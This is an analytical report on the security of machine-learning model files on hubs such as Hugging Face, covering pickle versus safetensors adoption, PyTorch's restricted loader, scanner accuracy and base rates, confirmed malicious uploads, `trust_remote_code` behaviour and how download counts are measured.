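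Casey, Damian and colleagues also read 418 posts and pull requests from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many people asked basic questions, such as how to load, save or convert a safetensors file. Others were adding support for the format to their own software. In one project, developers switched safetensors off because their model could not be saved in that format. Some posts again described models that behaved differently after conversion. The researchers take this as a sign that the format itself may affect a model's weights. But a safetensors file only records the numbers it is given, so a faulty conversion seems a more likely cause.

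Some people switched to safetensors for speed rather than security. When one developer questioned the need for the format, a Hugging Face employee described what an attacker could do with a pickle file, but another user replied that the main benefit was faster loading. EleutherAI makes both arguments in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, and says that safetensors files load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor.

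### PyTorch's restricted loader

A user who has only a pickle file can still reduce the risk by using a restricted loader. PyTorch's version, officially the weights-only unpickler, appeared in version 1.13 and became the default in version 2.6. Before importing any function or class named in the file, the loader checks the name against a list of permitted ones. The list includes PyTorch's number types, the functions that rebuild its arrays, and a few simple containers such as ordered dictionaries. If a name is not on the list, loading stops with an error before the function can run.

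A user who trusts the model can add the missing function to the list, or set `weights_only=False` to turn off the restrictions. People with older versions of PyTorch have to turn the restrictions on. The loader has no effect on programs that open files directly with joblib or Python's pickle module.

Kellas and colleagues tested how many existing models the loader would refuse. They took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories, used a tool called fickling to list the functions that each model imports without running the file, and compared these functions with PyTorch's default list. The process failed for 74 repositories. Of the remaining 1,426, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would refuse. Including the 74 failures would put the share between 14.6% and 19.5%.

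The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the survey, nearly a fifth of all downloads of pickle-only repositories. Only 36 functions and classes caused the refusals. Many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers, and most of the others came from smaller libraries such as flair. PyTorch could make many of these models loadable by adding a few names to its list, but each addition would give attackers one more function to use.

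The test gives no figure for pickle models in general because it left out repositories that also had another format and covered only the most popular third of the pickle-only ones. It also counted a repository as refused if just one of its models failed, even if the others would have loaded.

In a second test, Kellas and colleagues actually tried to load 252 harmless models, made with 16 libraries, and 84 malicious ones. The restricted loader blocked every malicious model but also refused 95 of the harmless ones (37.7%), more than twice the rate in the first test. More than half of these refusals were of models made with YOLOv11, an image recognition library, because the loader refused all 51 of them. Without YOLOv11, the rate is 22%. The remaining difference is unsurprising because they chose libraries that define their own kinds of model, which are the most likely to need functions that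 are not on PyTorch's list.

A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that a model is malicious. Kellas and colleagues' own tool, PickleBall, analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models need, then permits only those. It accepted 201 of the 252 harmless models and blocked all the malicious ones. Most users do not have such a tool. When PyTorch shows them an error, the easiest way to get the model working is to turn off the restrictions, which removes the protection for that file entirely.

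### The latest counts

Qin and colleagues published the most recent count in October 2026. They examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories, each with over 1,000 downloads a month and no more than a year old at the end of June 2026. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, 9,544 in total. The publishers of these 929 repositories included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular pickle model, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

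This is about a fifth of the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025, although Qin and colleagues searched for more extensions. But the two figures describe different groups of repositories. Kellas and colleagues included all repositories above the download threshold, regardless of age, while Qin and colleagues excluded those created before July 2025. The later study therefore measures what uploaders are doing now, but doesn't cover the older models that people still download.

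A change of defaults probably explains much of the difference between new and old repositories. Safetensors became the default format in 2023, as Laufer and colleagues note, so Hugging Face's tools now save models in that format automatically. Owners of models already on the hub had to convert them or accept a pull request that did so.

New repositories can lower the overall share of repositories with pickle even if nobody converts an old one. If all 16,661 repositories in the March 2025 survey had kept the same files and stayed above the download threshold, adding the 10,023 newer ones would give about 8,410 with pickle out of 26,684, or 32%. The real figure for 2026 could be higher or lower, because popular models change quickly and this calculation leaves out repositories created between the two studies. No 2026 count covers popular repositories of all ages.

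The widely repeated figure of 6.6% is not a reliable estimate of safetensors adoption. Laufer and colleagues reported in 2025 that 6.6% of models released with weights used the format, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) gives the same number. In a dataset of 1.86 million models, that would be at most 123,000. But *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) puts the number of Hugging Face models using safetensors at over 700,000 in the same year, which would be about 38% of 1.86 million. Laufer and colleagues worked from metadata without the weight files, so they may have missed many models whose metadata did not mention the format. The 6.6% figure also seems inconsistent with how rarely pickle appears in new popular repositories.

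In April 2026 safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). PyTorch is the main source of pickle models, so a change to its default format for saving files could reach developers who do not use Hugging Face's tools, although it would not convert files already uploaded.

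## What scanners find in model files

Hubs and security companies use scanners to find out what a particular file would do when someone opens it, since its format shows only what it could do. A hub-wide scan produces a count of files scanned and a much smaller count of files flagged. If someone reviews the flags, it also produces a far smaller count of files confirmed malicious.

Most scanners are static, meaning they check a file without running it. A dynamic scanner loads the model on an isolated machine and records what happens, which takes longer.

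The largest published scan is by Protect AI, a security company that has scanned models for Hugging Face since October 2024. Its report *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives totals as of April 1, 2025. Zhao and colleagues searched most of Hugging Face in 2024. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's own scan labels for pickle files in popular new repositories. Most recently, Ali and Case ran models from three hubs to see how the models behaved, in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026).

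| Scan | Scanned | Flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | No figure given |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | 3,960 suspicious functions or layers | 91 models |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 176,386 datasets | 679 suspicious functions | 9 dataset scripts |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 8,859 pickle files | 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution" | None of the 21 |
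| Ali and Case, March–May 2026 | 145,000 models | No separate figure | 41 models |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | A further 224,164 models | No separate figure | 105 models |

### Protect AI's flags

Protect AI's scanner flagged 51,700 models, equal to 3.7% of the repositories scanned, and found 352,000 issues in them. That is about seven issues per model, so a headline that quotes issues sounds much worse than one that quotes models. The company treats any file that can run its own code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a reasonable policy for a business deciding which files to let in, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many people are attempting attacks.

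The total also depends heavily on the scanner. In an earlier scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* counted 3,354 (about 0.8%) that could run code when loaded or used. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. By April 2025, Protect AI had added new detection modules and covered more formats. These changes could account for much of the rise from 0.8% to 3.7%.

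In January 2026 the company's public database listed 16,977 flagged models, according to Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, who wanted to know where software still used them. The database sorts threats into three categories:

- Deserialization threats are harmful code that runs when a program loads the file.
- Backdoor threats are hidden changes to the network's structure that make it give manipulated outputs when it receives a particular input.
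- Runtime threats are unsafe operations or hidden code that run when somebody uses the model.

Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at 289 of the flagged models that appeared in software projects. Of these, 237 had deserialization threats, 59 had runtime threats, and some had both. None had a backdoor threat.

The database held only a third as many models in January 2026 as the company had reported nine months earlier, but the two figures can't show a decline. The earlier figure combined "unsafe" and "suspicious" findings, so the database may have used a stricter threshold, and some models may have been deleted.

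Nguyen and colleagues call the 16,977 "vulnerable" and acknowledge that the labels are generated automatically. The list includes a tiny model that Hugging Face made for its software tests and YOLO11, a popular image recognition model that Qin and colleagues examined and judged benign. Three scanners had flagged YOLO11 for using `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. The model uses it to find an ordinary piece of its own network.

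### Models that people confirmed as malicious

Zhao and colleagues spent over three months scanning a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their tool, MalHug, analyzes files without running them. It looks for instructions that import or call functions in pickle files, and for Lambda layers, which can hold custom Python code, in Keras models. It turns the suspicious parts back into readable code and traces how data moves through them. Reading a user's login name or opening a network connection may be harmless, but code that sends the login name over the connection deserves a closer look. MalHug also searches for known patterns, such as commands that give an outsider remote control. Researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

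MalHug's first filter produced 4,639 hits in models and dataset scripts, which are small programs that prepare a dataset for use. Of these hits, 4,231 were uses of `getattr`, and Zhao and colleagues found nothing malicious in them. After the full analysis, they confirmed 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 were in pickle or a related format and 15 used Lambda layers. They also confirmed nine malicious dataset scripts, one of which stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

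Some of these confirmed cases were proofs of concept that researchers made to show that an attack would work, not attacks on real users. Ten of the models came from a single account, which had labeled them as research and warned people not to download them, but they still connected to outside servers and offered remote control of the user's computer. A reviewer has to guess the uploader's intentions in a case like this, and two careful reviewers could disagree.

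Ali and Case used a dynamic scanner, ModelShield. It loads and runs each model, records its requests to the operating system (such as to open a file or start another program) and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behavior. Their first scan covered models uploaded in six weeks of spring 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data science site that also hosts models. The 41 malicious models it found were all on Hugging Face. At the same rate, ModelScope would have had about twelve, so chance is unlikely to explain why it had none. One possible reason is that people who upload test attacks mostly choose the best-known hub.

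They then kept scanning Hugging Face until August 19 and found another 105. Of the 146 malicious models in total, Ali and Case describe only four as real-world malware:

- One posed as a version of the Qwen2 language model and gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it.
- One imitated a small fine-tuning file, collected details about the computer and its user accounts, and sent them to outside servers.
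- One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started command shells when loaded. ModelShield caught it within an hour of upload, by which time it had 126 downloads.
- One posed as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for login credentials, and opened a remote-control connection.

Scans found about one piece of real malware per 82,000 Hugging Face models, compared with one malicious model of any kind per 2,250. Many of the other 142 malicious models were probably tests. Protect AI, for example, runs a bounty program for reports of new weaknesses in model files, which gives researchers a reason to build malicious test files. Download counts are weak evidence of harm, because an unknown model that gets 126 downloads within an hour has probably attracted mostly automated programs.

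### Why most flags are wrong

Malicious models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a hub has a million models, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 99% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious models and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
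| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The scanner makes 10,098 flags and is right about 99 of them, or 1%. In general:

share of flags that are right = *bc* / ( *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f* )

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of all models that are malicious. The scanner catches a share *c* of the malicious models and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate. When *b* is one in 10,000, *f* matters far more than *c*. Raising *c* from 99% to 100% would add one correct flag, while halving *f* would remove 5,000 wrong ones.

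Ali and Case found a similar result in real models. They ran four static scanners on 10,000 models and pooled the flags. The scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, so 1.4% of the flags were correct. The false-positive rate was 5.6%, much higher than in the invented example, but malicious models were also eight times as common. Any one scanner alone would have produced fewer false flags than all four together.

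Qin and colleagues read the 21 files that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" and found that all of them were benign. Most were versions of YOLO that used `getattr`. The files came from popular repositories, where malware may be less likely to last, so the result doesn't mean that the label is always wrong. The researchers didn't check the 2,998 "caution" files in the same way.

### How often scanners are wrong

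Researchers usually test scanners on files they have already sorted into harmless and malicious. Ali and Case used the 336 models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled. Qin and colleagues expanded that collection to 1,051 and used it to test their own scanner, DITTO, which prompts a language model to judge how a file uses its suspicious functions.

| Scanner | Harmless flagged, set of 336 | Malicious missed, set of 336 | Harmless flagged, set of 1,051 | Malicious missed, set of 1,051 |
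|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 6.3% | 6.0% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 100% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| ModelAudit | 36.1% | 2.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 0% | 44.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0.7% | 0% |

The same scanner can do well on one set and badly on another. PickleScan's false-positive rate is more than four times as high on the larger set, which includes the 21 YOLO-like files and hundreds of others that Hugging Face had not scanned. Fickling missed nearly all the malicious files in Ali and Case's test and almost none in the other, apparently because they ran it in a way that left it unable to read PyTorch's archives. Qin and colleagues also exclude files that a scanner fails to process. ModelScan failed on about a fifth of their set, and the table does not count those files against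 it.

ModelShield's high miss rate depends partly on how "malicious" is defined. Of the 37 malicious files it missed, 16 only print a message. Ali and Case consider that harmless, while Kellas and colleagues count any such file as malicious because its author could have put a real attack there instead. Ali and Case also found that one of the 84 files labeled malicious has no harmful content, as did Qin and colleagues.

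High precision on a test set doesn't carry over to a hub, where malicious files are much rarer. In Qin and colleagues' test set, about one file in eleven is malicious, and roughly 93% of DITTO's flags were correct. With the same error rates on the hypothetical hub of a million models, DITTO would flag all 100 malicious models and about 7,000 harmless ones, so only 1.4% of its flags would be correct. The figure for a real hub might be higher, because many repositories contain only safetensors files, which should rarely cause false flags.

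Missed files are harder to count, since nobody reviews a file that no scanner has flagged. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case first found, ModelScan caught 12 and PickleScan caught 23. ModelShield caught all 41 only because its scan produced the list. In the test on 10,000 models, ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious ones. If it missed the same proportion in the first scan, that scan would have contained about 66 malicious models instead of 41, though with only eight cases, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 170. Files can also be labeled safe without being checked. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labeled harmful test files "Safe" although none of its scanners supported their format.

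### Are malicious uploads increasing?

Kellas and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues for a fivefold yearly increase in the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues describe the trend more cautiously, as "fluctuating but generally increasing". Their monthly chart covers 100 malicious models and scripts over more than two years, fewer than four a month on average, so the ten models from one account could create a peak by themselves.

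Deletions could also create a false increase in malicious models, because there had been much more time to delete those from 2022 than those from spring 2024. If the hub had deleted 80% of one year's malicious models and none of the next year's, equal numbers of uploads would look like a fivefold rise. The earliest models, dated March 2022, may also be older, because Hugging Face gave existing models a placeholder date.

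As scanners improve, their counts of malicious models can rise even when the actual number doesn't. If a scanner catches 30% of malicious models in the first year and 90% in the second, its count will triple even if the number of malicious models stays the same. A scanner that misses half of them every year will still show the right ratio between years.

False positives can hide a real increase in malicious models. If malicious models in the invented hub rose from 100 to 500, flags would rise only 4%, from 10,098 to 10,490. A small change to the scanner that raised its false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would almost double the flags, even with no new attacks. Trends in flags therefore mostly reflect changes in scanners and in harmless models.

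The confirmed counts from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues found 1.3 malicious models per 10,000 in data from 2024, and Ali and Case found 4.4 per 10,000 on Hugging Face in data from 2026. Zhao and colleagues searched models that had survived on the hub, some for years, while Ali and Case scanned new uploads, sometimes within hours, and covered more formats. Measuring a trend reliably would require applying the same method to new uploads over several years, with people reviewing the flags. Ali and Case come closest, but their data cover only about five months. Their rate on Hugging Face was 3.9 per 10,000 in the first scan and 4.7 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

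## Models that need their own code to load

Scanners for model files mostly examine the weights. But about one in 57 Hugging Face repositories also contains Python files that can run when somebody loads the model. These files are harder to judge than weight files because they are supposed to run code.

### Why some models come with code

A configuration file can only set options that a library already offers. If a model uses a part that the library lacks, such as a new kind of attention, the inventor has to write that part in Python, and everyone who uses the model needs the same code. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another.

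A model's inventor can upload its code next to the weights, which is quicker than asking the maintainers of Transformers to add it or leaving users to rewrite it themselves. *Getting a custom PyTorch LLM onto the Hugging Face Hub* (Thomas, 2026) describes doing this for a home-built language model. Users had to be able to load both the model and its tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that the model reads. Either one can need its own code.

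Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains the procedure using ResNet, an image recognition network. The developer writes two files, `configuration_resnet.py` to define the settings and `modeling_resnet.py` to build the network. Once the developer has registered both, Transformers adds an `auto_map` entry to the configuration when it saves the model. This entry specifies which file and which class within it a user's computer should load.

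### What happens when a user sets the flag

The steps on the user's side are in Hugging Face's *dynamic module utils*, a file of Transformers source code:

1. The library checks whether it has its own code for this type of network. If it does, and the user has not set the trust flag, it uses that and ignores the code in the repository.
2. If it has no code of its own and the user has not set the flag, it asks whether to run the custom code. Pressing Enter means no. After 15 seconds without an answer, loading stops with an error message that recommends `trust_remote_code=True`. A user who has already set the flag to True never sees the question.
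3. The library downloads the Python file named in the configuration, along with any other files from the repository that this file imports. It also checks that the user has the outside packages the code needs. If some are missing, loading stops and the user sees a `pip install` command for them.
4. It copies the files to a folder named after the repository and the commit hash.
5. If any of the files are new and the user has not pinned a revision, it prints a warning to check them for malicious code.
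6. Python runs the file from top to bottom. The library then takes the class it needs and builds the network.

The warning does not pause the program, so the code will normally have run before anyone could read the warning. The attacker's code can also be anywhere in the file, because Python runs all of a file's top-level statements when importing it, including those unrelated to the model. Even the error about missing packages could help an attacker, since the repository's author decides which packages the `pip install` command lists.

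Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the default for `trust_remote_code` as False. If a model needs custom code, though, a user who leaves the flag out is asked whether to run that code, and explicitly setting the flag to False produces an error instead.

The configuration can also point to code in a second repository. In that case, the `revision` setting pins the model but not the code, which has its own setting, `code_revision`. A user who pins only the model could still run code that was changed afterward. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, has the same two settings in its *dynamic module*.

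The `trust_remote_code` check has had gaps. Some repositories include code that changes how a model generates text, and Transformers used to run this code from a folder on the user's own disk without requiring the flag. Hugging Face's 2026 change, *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, closed that gap.

*Custom models*, from an older version of Hugging Face's documentation, described the flag as a way to make sure that users had read the code and trusted its author, but the library cannot check either. The current page, *Loading models*, advises users to load a specific commit and to be careful even though the hub scans every repository.

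### How many repositories contain custom code

The main count comes from *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, which Siddiq, Romel and colleagues completed in January 2026. They started with a list of 15 hubs and kept the five that were public, let researchers list every model, worked with standard loading functions and allowed custom code.

They counted a repository as having custom code if it met any of these conditions:

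- It had the tag `custom_code`.
- It contained a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`.
- It contained a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
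| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The results for PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab are both 100% because of how the hubs work. PyTorch Hub stores no models itself. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* explains that the hub uses a script called `hubconf.py` to fetch each model from GitHub and build it, so every model needs code by design. OpenMMLab has its own loading library, and Siddiq and colleagues included all its repositories without applying the rules.

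The paper says Hugging Face had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, but theCUBE Research's figure for that month is 2.43 million. The paper's count is probably from around October 2025, the date of the ModelScope total.

The rules also check whether a repository contains code, which can differ from whether a user needs that code. If Transformers has added support for a network since its release, users can load the model without the repository's code, but the rules still count it because of the old files. Many ordinary Python projects have an `__init__.py`, so a repository that includes a training project could be counted even if its model loads without custom code. The rules miss a model that needs custom code if that code is in a file named `modeling.py` or in another repository, unless the model's own repository has the tag or another matching file. The true share of models that need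 custom code could be somewhat above or below 1.74%.

On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the custom-code models generated text, and 13% were for feature extraction, which turns text or images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. On ModelScope, most were for scientific and other specialized work.

### Growth since 2022

In late 2022, users created fewer than a hundred custom-code repositories a month on Hugging Face. By 2025 they often created several thousand a month, with a peak of 4,898 in April. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the busiest months to famous releases: DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 (3,405 repositories), Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 in April, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in August (1,258).

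The explanation for January is plausible, because DeepSeek-R1 came with custom code and many people uploaded their own versions of it. The explanation for April is weaker, because Alibaba released Qwen-3 on April 29, which left two days for it to affect that month's total. August's total was about a quarter of April's, so it was a surge only compared with the months around it.

The whole hub grew quickly over the same three years, so these monthly totals can't show whether custom code became more common among new models.

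OpenCSG's figures mostly reflect copying. Of its 6,165 custom-code repositories, 4,876 (79%) date from June and August 2024. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the August spike to a new feature that let the hub copy thousands of repositories from elsewhere. Many of these are probably copies of models on other hubs, so the sum of the five counts, about 46,000 repositories, probably includes some models twice.

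### Which files run during loading

A repository's Python files often include training scripts, old versions and tools that play no part in loading the model. Siddiq and colleagues tried to exclude these with a reachability analysis. They treated the files that had matched their rules as entry points, then used a program called JARVIS to trace the functions and files that those entry points used, directly or indirectly. They discarded everything that the program did not reach.

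Suppose a repository has three files. `modeling_new.py` imports `attention.py`, and nothing imports `train.py`. The analysis would keep `modeling_new.py` and `attention.py` and discard `train.py`. On the real repositories, it kept 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files (52%).

Siddiq and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because a Python program's imports can depend on values set while it is running, and an analysis that only reads the code may miss them. But the analysis can also include files that Transformers never opens. Transformers runs the file named in the configuration and the files it imports, while the analysis also counts an `__init__.py` elsewhere in the repository as an entry point. It is also unclear whether they limited every tool to the 67,009 files. They say that they analyzed only those files, but they also write that they ran one tool, Bandit, on all the Python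 files from each repository.

### What four code scanners found

Siddiq and colleagues checked the code with four tools. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for security smells, patterns that often accompany a weakness. YARA searched the files for text and byte sequences associated with known malware, using 7,657 rules from 25 public collections.

| Hub | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
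| Hugging Face | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |

Each figure is the share of custom-code repositories with at least one finding. The figures are of little use for ranking the three large hubs because the order changes between columns. Among these hubs, OpenCSG has by far the highest share in the Bandit column but the lowest in the other three columns. ModelScope has the lowest Bandit share and the highest Semgrep share. For the two small hubs, the Bandit figures of 75% and 46.15% each represent 12 repositories with findings.

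On Hugging Face, Bandit produced about 95,000 findings in 2,824 repositories. Of these, 74,298 (78%) were `assert` statements, which stop a program if some condition is false. Bandit flags them because Python has a mode that skips them, which would be dangerous if one were checking a password. In model code, they more often check things like whether two arrays have matching sizes, and skipping that would at worst cause a crash or a wrong answer.

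Another 10,097 findings (11%) were supposed hard-coded passwords. Bandit's rules for these look at names, and its source code includes "token" in the list of suspicious words. In web software a token is often a login credential, but in a language model it is a piece of text. A tokenizer file that sets a default value for `eos_token`, which marks the end of a text, would trigger the rule. The documentation for one of the rules, Bandit's *B105*, warns that it can be noisy. Most of the custom-code models generate text, so a large share of the 10,097 findings are probably false alarms of this kind.

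The next largest group, with 4,415 findings (about 5%), involved code that downloads files without checking them, often because it does not pin a revision. The most common high-severity finding on Hugging Face occurred 56 times and involved a setting in a text-template library that can matter on web pages.

Semgrep's most frequently matched rule on Hugging Face was "numpy in pytorch", which flags code that mixes two numerical libraries. It produced 1,946 of about 4,600 findings but does not seem to be a security rule. Without it, the number of findings almost exactly matches the number that Siddiq and colleagues assign to some category of weakness, and the same is true for ModelScope and OpenCSG.

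The rest deserve more attention. There were 1,557 findings for using pickle with PyTorch and 494 for `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Whether `eval` is dangerous depends on where the text comes from, which the counts do not show. If the text is fixed in the file, `eval` runs only what the file's author wrote. If it comes from a user's request to a model running on a server, an outsider might be able to take over the server.

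**CodeQL.** One rule, "Timing attack against secret", produced 34,132 alerts on Hugging Face, or 98% of the total. A program that compares a password with a guess one character at a time takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right, so an attacker who can send many guesses and time the replies can work out the password. Code that builds a neural network on the user's own machine normally involves no secret and no attacker who can send guesses.

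CodeQL's *CWE coverage for Python* lists two rules under this name, one of which has "possible" in its identifier. If these rules treat "token" as a secret, as Bandit does, ordinary text-processing code would explain most of the alerts. On OpenCSG, about 4,900 alerts came from 31 repositories, which is a good reason to count repositories instead of alerts.

On Hugging Face, 83% of YARA's matches were for the signature of JT, a format for 3D engineering drawings. Python files that build language models are unlikely to contain such drawings. According to the National Archives, a JT file starts with the word "Version", followed a few characters later by "JT". A rule that looked only for "Version" would match the license notice at the top of many Python files, but Siddiq and colleagues do not say what caused the matches.

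Two other rules flag signs that a program is checking whether it is inside a virtual machine, as some malware does to avoid analysts. Each rule had 1,260 matches on Hugging Face and 164 on ModelScope, so the same pieces of text probably set off both. Siddiq and colleagues describe such matches as malicious code in their conclusion, but in their results section they are more careful and say the matches are not confirmed malware.

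They also tried four scanners for infected or malicious files (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) and found nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence of safety because the scanners mostly inspect stored model files and are not designed to judge Python source code. Nobody read the 67,009 files, so the number of malicious ones is unknown. Zhao and colleagues confirmed nine malicious dataset scripts, which shows that attackers do use plain Python on the hub.

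Smells are a poor way to detect malicious authors. Someone who wants to steal files from people who load a model can write a few lines of code that upload the files. That code needs no vulnerability and may contain no `assert`, `eval` or pickle. The first three tools can find carelessness by honest authors, which matters when a third party can send input to the model or change a file that it reads.

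### Why 1.74% can matter

A few of the repositories with custom code are well known. Siddiq and colleagues use the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes `configuration_deepseek.py`. This file defines the model's settings and runs when a user loads the model with the flag set to True. The part they reproduce is harmless, but an attacker who took over such a popular developer's account could reach far more people by changing one file than by uploading many unknown models.

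The 1.74% figure is not weighted by downloads, so it does not measure how often users load models with custom code. In the data that Jones and colleagues used, the 15,000 most-downloaded models accounted for about 99% of downloads. The 36,697 custom-code repositories could include all of those models or almost none, so their share of downloads could be very high or very low.

Derivative models add to the exposure. Someone who fine-tunes or compresses a model that needs custom code may upload a copy of its Python files with the new weights. If the original developer later fixes a bug in the code, the copies keep the old version.

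An attacker can also imitate this process by copying a harmless model, adding hostile code, and uploading the result as an improved version, which Siddiq and colleagues call a malicious fork. Users of the original already expect to set the flag, so they have no reason to be suspicious when asked to set it again. An attacker could instead change the code on its way to the user, for example in a mirror or in the copy stored on disk. Later loads could then run the altered version even though the original repository is clean.

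### What developers misunderstand about the flag

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions of the trust flag: 297 proposed code changes, 222 issue reports and 27 general discussions on GitHub, 39 discussions from Hugging Face's forum, and 27 posts from Stack Overflow. They included code changes and issue reports only if the title contained the flag's name. Two researchers then judged which discussions were relevant, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The two researchers' agreement score was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

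Most people in these discussions maintain software or had run into trouble. The discussions show what kinds of confusion exist, but not how common each kind is among the millions of people who load models. They also contain almost nothing about `trust_repo`, the equivalent flag in PyTorch Hub, because none of the 23 forum discussions collected for it was relevant.

The most serious mistake was thinking that the flag only lets the library read a model's metadata. Someone who believes this may set the flag without realizing that they are about to run a stranger's code. Some people confused the flag with revision pinning and thought that choosing a revision also turned on trust, or that turning on trust also chose a revision. Some also assumed that the flag works the same way in every library.

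Misplaced confidence extends beyond this flag. A survey in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that security-related wording led people to trust the settings it described. The same researchers found ways to run code in one such setting, Keras's "safe mode".

Many of the discussions were about getting the flag to work at all. Software often loads models through several layers of libraries, and one layer may fail to pass the setting on to the next. In LlamaIndex's *When I load model*, a developer had set the flag to True and still got the question, probably because the code set it for the model but left the tokenizer's settings commented out. A user of LMFlow, a toolkit for fine-tuning models, asked where to put the flag and learned that there were several places to change. In DeepSparse, another library, a newer version of the text-generation function no longer accepted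 the flag.

Other developers did not want to run the code. Some were entering models in public rankings that forbid it, and others worked under company security rules or used hosting services that block it. A few copied the repository and edited the files by hand, which avoided the flag but left them with code to maintain. Many asked for the model's code to be added to Transformers, where the library's maintainers would look after it and the flag would be unnecessary.

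Maintainers sometimes decide for all their users whether to trust a model's code. Bevenius, in *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run*, set the flag to True in a script belonging to llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, so that users would no longer be asked. Bevenius considered this safe because people have to download the model before they run the script, but they can download the files without reading them. fzyzcjy (2025), in *Fix fail to run Nemo Skills when need trust remote code*, proposed the same solution for a loading error in another project. The change sets the flag for any tokenizer a user specifies by name, including those from repositories the project's developers have never seen.

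## How concentrated downloads are

A weak or malicious repository may reach no machines or millions, depending on how many people download it. On Hugging Face, a tiny fraction of repositories gets almost all the downloads. The size of that fraction depends on how a download is defined, because the hub's public counter records file requests rather than the number of people making them.

### What Hugging Face counts as a download

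According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts one download each time its servers receive a request for one of a repository's designated "query files". Counting every file would make large models look more popular than small ones, because a repository can have dozens of weight files. By default, the query files are the configuration file `config.json` and three similar files. Some libraries have their own rule. For NeMo models, the hub counts requests for any file ending in `.nemo`.

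The hub's download count includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as the file's size or version. Hugging Face's software normally sends a HEAD request to check whether the copy on a user's disk is still current. A program that restarts a hundred times a day can therefore add a hundred downloads without fetching the weights again.

The hub counts every GGUF file because each one can be used alone. Someone who copies a whole repository with ten compressed versions of a model adds ten downloads, though Hugging Face notes that most people take only one file.

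The public download counts for models also include repeated requests from the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. For datasets, the hub counts all requests from one IP address within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Organizations can pay for anonymized logs of requests for their own models and use them to estimate the number of separate users. Everyone else has only the totals, which can change without explanation. In a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users found that the all-time counts of some models had gone down.

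Automated tests and restarts inflate download counts, while internal mirrors and offline copies lower them. A copy of a model under another account has its own counter, so the original's total also misses the copy's users. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes downloads as "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

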